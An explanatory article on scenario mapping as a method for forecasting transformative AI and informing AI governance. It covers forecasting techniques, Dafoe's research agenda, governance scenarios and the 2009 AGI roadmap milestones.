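# Scenario Mapping for Transformative AI and Its Use in AI Governance

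## Forecasts, scenarios and maps

Scenario mapping is a group of methods for studying how a technology or a society may develop. People who use them list many possible events or technologies and draw arrows to show which could help bring about which others. The result is a network of possible paths into the future, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a date or a probability and ordinary scenario planning gives a few separate stories. Ross Gruetzemacher, a forecasting researcher then at Auburn University in Alabama, grouped these methods under one name in 2019, although some were already decades old. He was interested in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that could steer advanced AI. Researchers in that field had asked for a map of what AI technology might become, and he thought these methods could be used to make one.

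### Transformative AI

*A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) defined transformative AI as any set of AI technologies with the potential to "dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life for social groups". This definition depends on AI's effect on society, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI), which older papers often call human-level AI, means a machine with roughly the breadth of human intelligence. Gruetzemacher counts AGI as transformative, but AI could also transform society without it. His extreme case is the engineer Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", in which a great many specialised systems together do the work of a general one. He also preferred the wider target for a practical reason, which is that human-level intelligence has no definitive test and could in theory come from one algorithm or from a combination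 of quite different parts.

The wider term, "transformative AI", is also used loosely. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reserved it for AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of AI researchers that Gruetzemacher ran with David Paradice and K.B. Lee, defined it as AI that replaces people for at least half of economically useful work.

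Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed three levels of AI-driven change. All of them involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo, whatever its knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI makes this kind of change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. The middle level, transformative AI, changes most important parts of life, as electricity did, and a broad rise in productivity would be one sign of it. Radically transformative AI would shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did.

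The levels make it easier to see when two people are talking about different things. They are less useful for classifying an actual system, because they are based on its potential, which nobody can determine in advance by examining the system. They also combine how broad a change is and how extreme it is into a single scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose examples in which both increase together, and they concede that autonomous weapons, which they place at the lowest level, could have much wider effects if the weapons led to a war between great powers.

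### Forecasts

A forecast estimates how likely something is, or when it will happen, in a form that people can later score. It therefore needs a forecasting target, which is a precisely defined event or quantity, such as "a computer beats the world chess champion in a match by the end of 1997". "AI reaches human level by 2050" is too vague to score unless someone defines "human level".

Trend extrapolation, the simplest statistical forecasting method, extends a line through past data. Its standard success is chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997, as one did. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contrast this with most earlier AI forecasts, whose targets were far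 less specific. Transformative AI lacks the thirty years of data that chess had, and it has no rating scale that applies to both people and programs. A trend may also be impossible to sustain. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the computation used to train landmark AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months between 2012 and 2018, and critics replied that the pace could not last long because costs were growing much faster than computing was getting cheaper. Even so, Gruetzemacher cites studies in which statistical forecasts of technology were more accurate than those from other methods. Forecasters of advanced AI rely on human judgment largely because they lack the data that statistical methods need.

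Judgmental methods collect and combine people's estimates. A survey asks each expert once, separately. The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, questions experts anonymously over two or more rounds and gives them a summary of the answers and comments between rounds, so they can reconsider without having to defend a position in front of colleagues. It can also serve purposes other than prediction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a version of it to set research priorities for AI forecasting. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part, and asked them four open questions. The facilitators merged duplicate answers and sent the list back for comment. Then 12 of the experts scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The question of how to identify the most plausible paths to various transformative AI technologies scored above average for importance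 (4.2, against 3.83 for all questions) but below average for feasibility (2.83, against 3.35). Only nine people scored it, so these numbers are rough.

Prediction markets combine forecasts through prices instead of a facilitator. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. One comparison that Gruetzemacher cites found markets better for short-term, straightforward questions and Delphi useful for a wider range, including very uncertain ones. Superforecasting came out of tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency. Organisers identify people with unusually good forecasting records and combine their estimates statistically. This method has beaten prediction markets on geopolitical questions, but Gruetzemacher reports that it does no better than a coin toss for events more than five years away. Delphi's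 record is harder to judge because many academic tests used students instead of experts, and Gruetzemacher knew of no study that had checked the quality of its technology forecasts.

In 2019, most experts placed transformative AI decades away, well outside the range in which any of these methods had been shown to work.

### Scenarios

A scenario describes one possible future, or one event within it, and need not carry a probability, so it cannot be scored like a forecast. A company can prepare for both an oil shortage and an oil glut without predicting either. According to List (2007), in *From scenario planning to scenario network mapping*, the practice began with forecasters who were dissatisfied with the accuracy of statistical forecasts beyond a few years. The word "scenario" has a reputation for vagueness, but Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, examined more than 400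 full and partial definitions and found that people in the field share more vocabulary than they tend to say. People use scenarios to prepare. *Scenario planning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests choosing early indicators that show which scenario is under way and looking for features common to all the scenarios, which plans can then rely on.

Reviews usually divide the field into three schools. The most popular is intuitive logics, which grew up at RAND in the 1950s and 1960s and is also called the Shell approach because Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in the 1970s. A team picks an issue, lists the factors and broad driving forces that affect it, and ranks them by uncertainty and impact. The team builds its stories around those that rank high on both, called critical uncertainties, and then tests its plans against every story. A common shortcut crosses two critical uncertainties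 in a two-by-two grid, with one scenario per corner. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* uses a similar pair: whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress stays gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. This yields five core scenarios, each with two endings. The basic method doesn't use probabilities. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) explains that the aim is to explore the limits of what is possible, and that the group decides together what counts as plausible.

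The school of probabilistic modified trends also began at RAND in the 1960s, and it starts from numbers. In trend-impact analysis, an analyst extrapolates a trend and then adjusts it for events that could change it. Cross-impact analysis also accounts for how these events affect one another's probabilities. Suppose experts give a cheap new chip a 40 percent chance of arriving by some date and household robots a 50 percent chance, and judge that the chip would raise the robots' chance to 70 percent. These estimates are consistent only if the robots' chance without the chip is about 37 percent, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.37 ≈ 0.5. If the experts find 37 percent implausible, they have to revise another estimate.

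La Prospective, the French school, arose separately in the 1950s to serve national planning, and it combines stories with formal tools. One such tool, morphological analysis, lists the main dimensions of a problem and the values each could take, then examines the combinations. Four dimensions with three values each give 81 combinations. Wright and colleagues note that the French school, like probabilistic modified trends, is concerned with the most probable scenarios and requires consultants who know the modelling tools. They also associate it with normative scenarios, which describe a future worth aiming for.

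The division into three schools is a convenience, and other reviewers count differently. *The Current State of Scenario Development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) lists eight categories of technique with 23 variations. The threefold division draws on *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005), which repeats another writer's description of the field as "methodological chaos".

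Conventional scenarios are of limited help in understanding how a technology might develop because there are few of them and they are not connected to each other. List gives an example from 1997, a two-by-two grid of futures for the internet that crossed interactive with passive use, and mass with minority use. All four came true at once, so the grid had classified things that would coexist rather than alternatives. A small grid also omits many possibilities. Two yes-or-no uncertainties give four combinations and ten give 1,024, so a team that keeps only the top two of ten discards nearly all the combinations before writing any scenarios. Roth (2024) similarly argues that standard scenario planning systematically omits scenarios that could prove critical, and proposes a digital method to find them.

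### Maps

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) defines scenario mapping techniques by two properties. They set no limit on the number of scenarios (Gruetzemacher's paper a month later has "no strict limit"), and they represent the scenarios as a directed graph, in which nodes stand for scenarios and arrows for causal relations between them. These techniques include scenario network mapping, which is done in workshops, and fuzzy cognitive maps, which attach numbers to the nodes and arrows so that a computer can calculate effects. Gruetzemacher added his own technique, judgmental distillation mapping, to put probable dates on a map of technologies.

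Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that traditional methods produce 2 to 8 scenarios and a scenario network 30 to 50. List, who invented scenario network mapping, gives similar figures, usually three or four scenarios in a conventional set and 40 or 50 in a network, after a workshop has condensed about 200 events. These figures overstate the difference a little because they count different things. A conventional scenario describes a whole future, typically in five to ten pages according to List, while a scenario in a network may be a single event or technology, and the whole futures are the paths through the network.

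A map with four nodes, based on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's discussion of how radical transformation might come about, shows what the arrows add. The first two nodes are computers that people can operate in ordinary language and "decision engines", systems that learn from large stores of past data to make decisions on their own. An arrow runs from each to a third node, a system that combines the two, and from there another runs to a fourth, AI that can do most current jobs. A final arrow runs straight from decision engines to the fourth node. It represents the conjecture, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention in a footnote, that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could reach general intelligence by itself.

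A forecast of this future would put a date on the last node, and a story would follow one route to it. The drawing shows that decision engines lie on both routes and language on only one, so a route remains if language stalls but not if decision engines fail. It also shows how delays would affect timing. Suppose language interfaces are three years off, decision engines are eight, and combining them takes two more. The combined system would then arrive in ten years, and language could slip by five years without delaying it. Someone who has only the figure "ten years" would not know this, or which news should change the estimate. Two experts might also agree on ten years while disagreeing about every arrow in the drawing.

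A bare graph does not show whether the combined system needs both inputs or only one, how strong each influence is, or how long each step takes. Somebody has to add those judgments, and the map will be only as good as they are. The map also cannot reveal a node that nobody thought of.

Gruetzemacher argues against forecasts that consist only of dates. Nobody knew which designs would lead to broadly capable AI, so a method had to cover several possible paths, and a single date doesn't show them. The targets were also vague. In a survey he reports, of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, the median estimate was 45 years until "high-level machine intelligence" and 120 years until the automation of all human jobs, though many readers would take the two to be nearly the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2020, writing that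 timelines probably lose value because they predict "abstract, poorly defined notions".

He wanted to keep dates, and his method attaches probability distributions over dates to the nodes of a map, starting with nearer technologies that ordinary forecasting methods can handle and working forward. The argument shows that a date alone is not enough to plan with, but it would be much harder to show that a map would be accurate. Gruetzemacher and Paradice acknowledged that planners normally used these techniques for the forces around a new technology, such as markets and the pace of research in neighbouring fields, rather than for its technical components. The 2020 agenda supported the idea of separate timelines for many plausible scenarios but concluded that the work would probably be too difficult.

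## Why AI governance research asks for a map of the technology

Gruetzemacher tried to meet a request from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out a research agenda for a field that had few researchers. He distinguished the field from AI safety, which studies how to build AI that behaves as intended.

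He explained the urgency by imagining that, a year from now, a leading lab concludes that a big push lasting 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas like hacking, persuasion or strategy. Nobody in this scenario knows which abilities will come first, how they will work, or whether several modest ones could add up to something transformative. Governments and labs would have to rely on whatever researchers had worked out beforehand.

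### Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters and compares them to parts of building a city. The technical landscape is like the facts about materials, such as trends in the price and strength of steel. AI politics is like the competing aims of developers, residents and businesses, and the ways they could avoid harming one another. Ideal governance is like the master plan. He calls the technical landscape a foundation for the other two and splits it into mapping what is possible, assessing progress, and AI safety.

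Dafoe begins the part on mapping with a reason it might be unproductive. If progress at some point becomes both sudden and broad, most transformative capabilities will arrive together, leaving little order to study. This could happen, for example, if AI depends on inputs that are useless without each other. Suppose that AI capability equals min(X, Y, Z), the smallest of algorithms (X), hardware (Y) and data (Z). If hardware and data are at 1 and algorithms are at 0, capability is 0. A breakthrough that raises algorithms to 1 then raises capability to 1 at once, with no added hardware or data. Dafoe calls the unused hardware and data an "overhang". But he also notes that AI progress has tended to be gradual and uneven, with programs far above human level at some games and far below it at others. If that continues, some transformative capabilities will arrive long before others.

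For that case Dafoe asks researchers to list the kinds of AI that people could build, the probable order of their arrival, and the achievements each one requires first. He doesn't mention directed graphs, but a list of prerequisites is most of what one contains. He also wants to know each technology's strategic properties. A defence-biased technology makes attacking harder relative to defending, which Dafoe thinks generally steadies a world with several powers. A destruction-biased technology makes it easy to destroy value, even if the attacker can't capture any. Other technologies might give an advantage to whoever moves first, or concentrate power. The order of arrival matters here too, and he asks how likely it is that AI able to give wise advice will come before AI able to deliver a decisive cyberattack.

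Assessing progress is more quantitative. Dafoe proposes measuring the main inputs to AI research (computing power, talent, data, insight and money) separately for each important company and country. Researchers would then try to model how these inputs produce capabilities, and combine the models with expert judgment to make forecasts. He complains that experts make occasional ad hoc predictions, that nobody measures how accurate these are, and that the experts perhaps adjust their views informally afterwards. He would prefer explicit theories that make many predictions, so that even a bad theory would provide hard evidence of ignorance.

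### What makes a good forecasting target

In an appendix, Dafoe gives six criteria for forecasting targets. A target should be relevant, meaning that it indicates an important economic, security or technical achievement, such as a capability that threatens many people's jobs. It should also be accurate. If E means that the important event has happened or is near, and Y means that someone has reached the target, he wants P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) both close to 1. When E is unlikely, they must be very close to 1 for Y to be strong evidence of E. If E has a 5 percent chance and both figures are 0.9, the probability of E given Y is only (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 32 percent. With both figures at 0.99, it is about 84 percent. A target can fail this test because a developer finds a way to reach it without the underlying ability, or because it becomes a famous symbol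 and attracts effort for that reason alone.

The third criterion is that the target be specified well enough that judges won't later have to ask what the question meant. The fourth is that it be uncertain in the near term. An outcome that forecasters gave even odds provides one bit of information, while one they gave a 1 percent chance provides about 0.08 bits on average, because it nearly always turns out as expected. The fifth is that the target be "epistemically temporally fractal", meaning that skill at the near-term forecast should be evidence of skill at long-term ones. Dafoe thinks this is more likely when the same causes will still be at work later.

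His last criterion is that the targets in a set should not largely duplicate one another and should ideally cover all the causal pathways to the achievements that matter. Checking this requires some list of the pathways, so the forecasting work in the agenda depends on the mapping work.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommended Dafoe's criteria in 2020 but reported that writing targets that met them remained very difficult. They added that experts might write targets that were perfectly scorable but useless to a policymaker, and suggested asking decision makers which past targets would have helped them.

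### From technical facts to rules

Dafoe's agenda supports roughly the following argument for the map, though he does not set it out formally. A rule about AI has to name what it restricts and whom it binds, and someone has to be able to check compliance. Technical facts determine which rules can meet these conditions. Counting chips is useful only if dangerous systems need a lot of them, and outside inspection is useful only if outsiders can observe whether a system is safe. These facts are unknown for systems that don't exist yet, and they probably differ between routes to advanced AI. Dafoe wants to set up governance institutions early, while the stakes are still low, so their designers have to make choices before they know which route AI development will take. They therefore need an account of the plausible routes and of what each would allow a rule to do.

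Dafoe considers one such technical fact, the cost of safety. On the most optimistic view, developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for 1 to 10 percent of what it costs to develop a system. A middle view puts the figure at 10 to 100 percent, and the most pessimistic puts it at more than 100 percent, perhaps far more. If safety reduces performance only slightly, and small advantages in performance bring little extra profit or power, the world can manage without radical new institutions. The problem becomes much harder, and may need extreme solutions, if safety greatly reduces performance and small advantages bring large gains in profit or power.

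Matthijs Maas later generalized this argument in *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review. He uses "strategic parameters" to mean the features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate or viable. Some are technical, such as the course of AI development. Others concern who will build and deploy the systems, and what governments can do. He observes that many disagreements about strategy stem from different views of these parameters.

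Three ways in which advanced AI might arrive show how much the rules could differ.

In one scenario, training a dangerous AI system takes many thousands of specialised chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher, who work on technical governance at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the frontier of AI this way. Governments can then track chip sales, inspect large data centres, license the few companies that own them and negotiate a ceiling with other countries. Rivals can also see each other's projects fairly well. This matters if countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage one another, an arrangement Barnett and Scher think would be stable only while projects stay visible and vulnerable. Even in this scenario, rules on training are not enough. Dafoe points out that the hardware used for an expensive training process could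 afterwards run thousands of copies of the resulting system, so a thief might need far fewer chips to run the system than its developer needed to train it.

In another scenario, someone discovers a much more efficient algorithm, and a university group or a criminal gang can train the same system on hardware they can easily buy. Governments then learn very little from counting chips, and a licence binds only the people who apply for one. Barnett and Scher note that a pause is harder to coordinate when more actors can do frontier work. Governments would have to rely more on keeping the algorithm secret for as long as possible and on defending against misuse. How well this would work depends on whether the technology favours defence over attack. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic, because biological weapons in particular look much easier to make than to defend against.

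Advanced AI might also arrive as many narrow services, none of them general or obviously dangerous, as in Drexler's scenario. Regulators would then have no decisive training run to inspect. Rules for each use, such as medicine, trading or weapons, would make more sense, provided somebody also monitored how the services interacted. Dafoe uses the term "systemic risks" for harms that emerge from many competing and cooperating agents. His example is AI that shifts the military balance too quickly for norms to adapt and so makes an inadvertent nuclear war more likely, without any accident or misuse of AI. A licensing scheme for the largest training runs could work as intended without reducing such risks.

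The first situation can also turn into the second. Suppose that a dangerous system needs 20,000 chips today and a treaty covers every site with more than 10,000. If better algorithms halve the requirement each year, it falls to the treaty's threshold in one year and to 625 chips in five. The negotiators would need a forecast of the requirement as well as its present value. Barnett and Scher rate the trend in computing requirements among their most important research questions and mark it as relevant to every scenario they consider.

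### How far later work has filled the gap

Two years after Dafoe's agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that mapping the technological landscape was critical to it, "yet little work on this topic is publicly known". They added in a footnote that people were sharing significant work on this and similar topics only through platforms such as Google Docs. Some of the apparently missing work therefore existed but was unpublished, and outsiders could not have judged how large the gap was. Gruetzemacher developed and demonstrated two mapping techniques in his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which has the same main title as his earlier survey.

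By 2023 much had been written about the technical landscape of advanced AI. Maas sorts this work by the forms that advanced AI might take, the paths to it, the timelines, and the trajectory, which includes how sudden progress might be and whether there would be warning signs. He lists ten families of paths, including scaling up existing methods with more computing power and data, imitating evolution, simulating a human brain in detail, giving AI a robotic body, and building a simple system that can improve itself. Most of the recent attention had gone to scaling. He also reports pervasive disagreement about whether many, or even any, of these paths would work.

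Maas estimates that his review captures at best about 70 percent of the research on many of its questions, partly because much of it is unpublished. The review's format is a more important limit here, because it is an annotated list that doesn't show which technologies the ten paths share or what each would require first. Some of the works he cites do model causal pathways, but they focus on how AI could lead to catastrophe. Maas also found that the literature describing the problem was better organised than the literature drafting concrete proposals, which suggests that understanding the technology was no longer the most neglected part of the field.

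Barnett and Scher's agenda of May 2025 has about 400 research questions and something closer to a drawing. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them.
- US National Project: the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
- Light-Touch: private companies carry on with little government interference, much as they did in 2025.
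- Threat of Sabotage: countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening to disrupt it.

Their "rough tree" diagram shows how one scenario could lead to another, assuming the world avoids catastrophe at each step. They favour the first scenario and call the other three reckless and dangerous, so readers should treat their risk ratings as part of a case for a policy.

Barnett and Scher's scenarios map politics more than technology. They assume that, without intervention, AI will far surpass human experts in many domains, perhaps in the 2020s, and the scenarios branch on how governments respond. Technical uncertainty appears in the research questions, such as whether controlling computing power is workable at all. The UK government's scenarios for 2030 likewise describe a handful of whole futures. Both are useful to planners, but neither provides the mapping Dafoe asked for, an account of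 which capabilities could come in which order and what has to precede them.

### Could governance do without the map?

When nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the outcomes, planners often look for policies that work tolerably well in any future. Governments could approach AI this way, but they could only test a policy against futures that somebody has thought of. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn that overly narrow assumptions about AI futures are "especially dangerous" because the effects may be irreversible.

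Barnett and Scher present their Off Switch as something that people with different views of the risks should all want, but how well it would work depends on how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous system. They argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should support it, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and international instability. Many of their methods work through control of chips, and they list the question of what levers exist apart from computing power and security as important and open. If a small group could train a dangerous system with few chips, controlling chips would do much less to stop it.

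The objection still weakens the case for a detailed map. Checking a policy against many futures requires a wide list of them, but not dates or probabilities. The comparison of large clusters, cheap training and narrow services used no arrows either. Arrows are needed when the order of events changes the decision, as in Dafoe's question about wise advice and cyberattacks, or when a government wants to know which development should make it switch plans. A simpler substitute is to plan for the earliest plausible date, such as the date by which strong AI has a 10 percent chance of existing. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted rated this approach 3 out of 5 for importance, well below the average question.

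### Will it go out of date?

Maas warned that his own review would soon be outdated, and the fate of a map of human-level AI drawn up at a 2009 workshop suggests that such maps can date quickly. Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that within ten years progress in playing video games had called 43.75 percent of the map into question, and that language models had brought the total to arguably more than half. They cautioned that it would be extreme to treat these numbers as a realistic measure of progress towards human-level AI.

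Gruetzemacher replies that a network is easy to revise, because its users can add, remove or move individual scenarios when new information comes in. He suggested repeating his full mapping process only about once a year, since it takes a lot of expert time, perhaps at a workshop attached to an annual conference. The drawing is easy to revise, but the judgments behind it are harder to update, because a single surprise can change many of the arrows at once and the experts then have to reconsider all of them.

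How a map becomes outdated also matters. If researchers reach a milestone and it meant what the mapmakers thought, the map was right and now shows how far the technology has progressed. If a program passes the milestone without the general ability that the milestone was supposed to indicate, the map was wrong in the way that Dafoe's accuracy criterion is meant to exclude. The figure of "more than half" doesn't distinguish between these cases. Progress by a route missing from the map is worse than either, and yearly revision would only record it afterwards.

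### Does it help the people building AGI?

The objection about dual use is harder to answer, because no map can inform regulators without also informing companies. In the four-node example in the previous section, learned decision-making lay on every route to AI that can do most jobs. That would give a regulator a reason to monitor research on it and a company a reason to invest in it.

The early mapping papers did not treat this as a problem. Gruetzemacher and Paradice addressed their proposal to researchers working on human-level AI and hoped that a mapping exercise would expose blind spots in existing ideas about how to build it. They suggested a public wiki describing every known design and its components. They saw "little downside" and wrote that the gains to research on human-level AI could be substantial. They expected builders to learn from the map, which makes it hard to argue that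 builders would learn nothing from it.

A month later, Gruetzemacher was more careful, noting that detailed scenario networks might contain sensitive information unsuitable for public release and that public reports could use a few conventional scenarios instead. The experts consulted in 2020 rated the question of what information hazards AI forecasts create, and how to guard against them, 4.17 out of 5 for importance. Barnett and Scher count security for algorithmic secrets among their most important questions in all four scenarios. Publishing a thorough guide to promising designs would be hard to reconcile with that priority.

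But outsiders can't correct a map that is kept secret, and the 2020 footnote about Google Docs suggests that the field already had this difficulty. A better compromise may be to leave out the engineering. To choose between the rules discussed above, a government needs to know how much computing power a route requires, how many organisations could follow it, and whether outsiders could tell if one did, but not which learning algorithm goes with which kind of memory. A map without those details would help a builder much less, but it would also differ from the one that Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed, which was meant to show how the technical components of human-level AI might fit together.

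## The 2009 AGI roadmap workshop and scenario network mapping

In October 2009, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel, who both worked on general AI systems, organised a workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville where researchers tried to agree on a roadmap to AGI. The organisers wanted a series of milestones for measuring progress from the AI of the day to human-level AI. The group came up with seven milestones but no path between them. Gruetzemacher and Paradice, who proposed their own map ten years later, took this as a reason to try a different method, scenario network mapping, which Dennis List of the University of Adelaide had developed for planning in organisations.

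### The workshop

Only 13 people took part, all chosen by the organisers because human-level AI was their main research subject. Adams, Arel and colleagues reported the results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They thought the greatest obstacle to AGI, apart from the technical and theoretical problems, was that researchers had no common framework for working together or comparing results. For instance, nearly every project that gave an AI system a robotic or simulated body had used its own setup, which was incompatible with everyone else's.

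The workshop used technology roadmapping, a method from industry. Gruetzemacher describes three phases: preparing, building the map (commonly in workshops) and following up. Companies use the method to organise research and development, and the Semiconductor Industry Association used it to align the goals of a whole industry. According to Gruetzemacher, its weaknesses are a lack of rigour and a heavy reliance on visual aids.

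A technology roadmap typically shows one sequence of steps from a known starting point to a desired result. The Knoxville group began without either one. They chose as their destination a test that Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, had proposed in 2005. Human-level AI would be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay, as a general system that people could teach rather than a collection of special-purpose programs. The starting point was harder to settle because each approach to AGI began somewhere different. The group eventually used human childhood and charted development from birth to adulthood.

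They drew this as a grid. The vertical axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages of individual development: sensing and moving (up to age 2), forming mental images and language (2 to 6), basic logic and arithmetic (6 to adolescence), and reasoning about hypothetical cases. The horizontal axis uses three ideas from Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the child's social surroundings: how speech turns into private thought, what a child can do with help but not alone, and the tools a culture hands down, such as books and calculators. Adams and colleagues call both axes developmental stages, but they also describe Vygotsky's ideas as concepts. A child doesn't pass through these ideas in turn, so it is hard to say what moving one column to the right means.

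Participants had submitted test scenarios before the meeting, and the group placed them on the grid as milestones. They used "scenario" to mean a set of tasks in a particular environment, with assumptions about how the AI system interacts with that environment, which is closer to an exam than to the stories planners write.

### Why the group could not agree on one path

Gruetzemacher and Paradice, drawing on Goertzel's later books, report that each participant already had a design for AGI and tended to favour the route that suited it. According to Adams and colleagues, researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often assumed that a system should learn to see and move before it learned language and reasoning, while those who worked with formal logic found it more natural to start with language and inference and add perception later. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp,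 so the group specified no order beyond what the grid implied. Adams and colleagues present this as a strength, because people with different designs could all use the same milestones. The organisers were disappointed, and later compared AGI to the peak of a mountain range, with many ways up and no means of telling from the bottom which is easiest.

In the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, written within days of the workshop, a participant raised a more basic difficulty, that nobody really knew how intelligence works or whether it rests on a few powerful principles or on "a huge kludge of random techniques". The shape of any map depends on the answer. If there are a few principles, one discovery might bring several milestones within reach at once, whereas separate techniques would probably yield them one at a time.

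Other AGI researchers were just as divided. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a poll of 21 people who attended an AGI conference that year. They agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones in the poll, but they had little agreement on the order in which AI would pass a Turing test (imitate a person in conversation), do third-grade schoolwork and do Nobel-quality science.

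Later roadmaps came from smaller teams. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu planned to develop early applications in several areas at once, including video games. In 2016 Tomas Mikolov and two colleagues proposed a simulated "kindergarten" in which a scripted teacher sets tasks for a learning program and rewards it. Gruetzemacher and Paradice call this the only end-to-end description of how to train a human-level AI, but it lacked concrete proposals for some hard parts, such as long-term memory. In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues listed ingredients of humanlike learning, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's minds. Neither team drew a graph showing how the parts depended on each other. The closest thing was a flow chart from the AI Roadmap Institute, but it dealt more with a race between AI developers than with technology.

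### The seven milestones in 2026

The general video-game learning milestone covers the widest range of development on the 2009 grid. One system has to learn many kinds of game, including some its developers have never seen. It gets only the game's picture, sound and a controller, with no access to its internal program, and its score depends partly on how quickly it learns. The famous game-playing systems of the following decade did less. DeepMind's AlphaStar mastered a single game, StarCraft II, and the company's 2015 Atari system had to be trained separately for each game. General-purpose models in 2026 come closer because the same model can take up a new game without retraining. But the milestone also includes three-dimensional games such as Half-Life, so success at slow or text-based games alone wouldn't meet it.

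Reading comprehension is the milestone that AI has most clearly reached in substance. Adams and colleagues wanted a system to work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass the tests that children take. This includes understanding picture books, where the pictures may carry most of the story, and judging an author's purpose and fairness. Current models can answer questions about a story, describe its illustrations and criticise its argument. The workshop imagined a system that would start with picture books and move up, but developers trained current models on huge quantities of text written mostly for adults.

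In the school scenario, the AI attends a real high-school class as a simulated student on a screen. Hidden staff may handle speech and gesture recognition if necessary, so the system can concentrate on the lessons. The scenario also includes surveys of the other students about the AI's social behaviour, and perhaps a measure of whether its presence helps them learn. Today's models handle high-school coursework easily, but exam results don't show how well they would behave socially or help classmates learn.

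The story and scene comprehension milestone requires a system to retell a film in words or turn a written story into something like a film. Models that describe or generate video now do both in some form. How well they understand space is less clear. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8 percent on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark called SPACE, while GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8 percent in tests by the Center for AI Safety. People average 88.9 percent. Newer models may have closed the rest of the gap, but the benchmark tests only one of the abilities the milestone requires.

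The preschool milestone has a robot version and a simulated one. The suggested preschool has areas for building blocks, conversation, handling objects, ball games and acting. In one sample task, Sam leaves the room, Ben moves a ball from the red box to the blue one, and the AI system has to say where Sam will think the ball is. A language model can answer this as a typed question. In another task, a teacher bends the robot into a pose, and the robot must stand up normally and then repeat the pose. Success with typed questions is very little evidence that a system could do this.

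The Wozniak test is named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it, and the householder must have no connection with its developers. In the Foresight Institute report, the participant who proposed the test gave an economic reason for choosing coffee. Developers could program most of the necessary skills by hand, but building a coffee maker into the robot would be much cheaper. On this argument, the only economical way to approach the test is to give the robot general learning skills, which it could also use for similar household chores.

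The last milestone, and the roadmap's destination, is Nilsson's employment test. It measures what AI could do, not what employers have adopted. People still do most paid work, but that alone doesn't settle whether AI could pass. Much paid work is physical, so a system would need most of the skills in the Wozniak test and many others.

Adams and colleagues worried that someone might pass a long list of tests by bundling separate narrow programs. Instead, a single model does nearly all of the text-based milestones. The grid was a poorer guide to the order in which AI would reach the milestones. It places preschool below high school, yet AI systems mastered high-school coursework while the physical half of preschool was still difficult. If the group had drawn a roadmap that followed the stages of childhood, it would probably have been wrong.

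### The 2019 estimate

In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that AI progress had called more than half of the map into question, but they don't explain the calculation. The share they gave to video games, 43.75 percent, is exactly seven sixteenths, so they may have counted squares on the grid. If so, video games weigh heavily in the estimate because the workshop drew that milestone across every level of development.

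Adams and colleagues had suggested a different measure of progress. They listed 14 broad areas of human competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and proposed counting how many of the abilities in those areas a system showed across several scenarios. They would consider 25 percent interesting, 50 percent very substantial progress, and 90 percent close to AGI. Nobody can convert a share of the grid into a share of these abilities.

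Gruetzemacher and Paradice warned against reading the numbers as progress towards human-level AI, but they thought it would be equally extreme to dismiss them entirely. In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, they again called the amount of true progress debatable, but judged the 2009 milestones a much better guide to progress than forecasts had been. That seems fair for reading and schoolwork, where AI did advance in ways the milestones could capture. It is weak support for mapping, though, because the useful part was a list of tests and not any connection between them.

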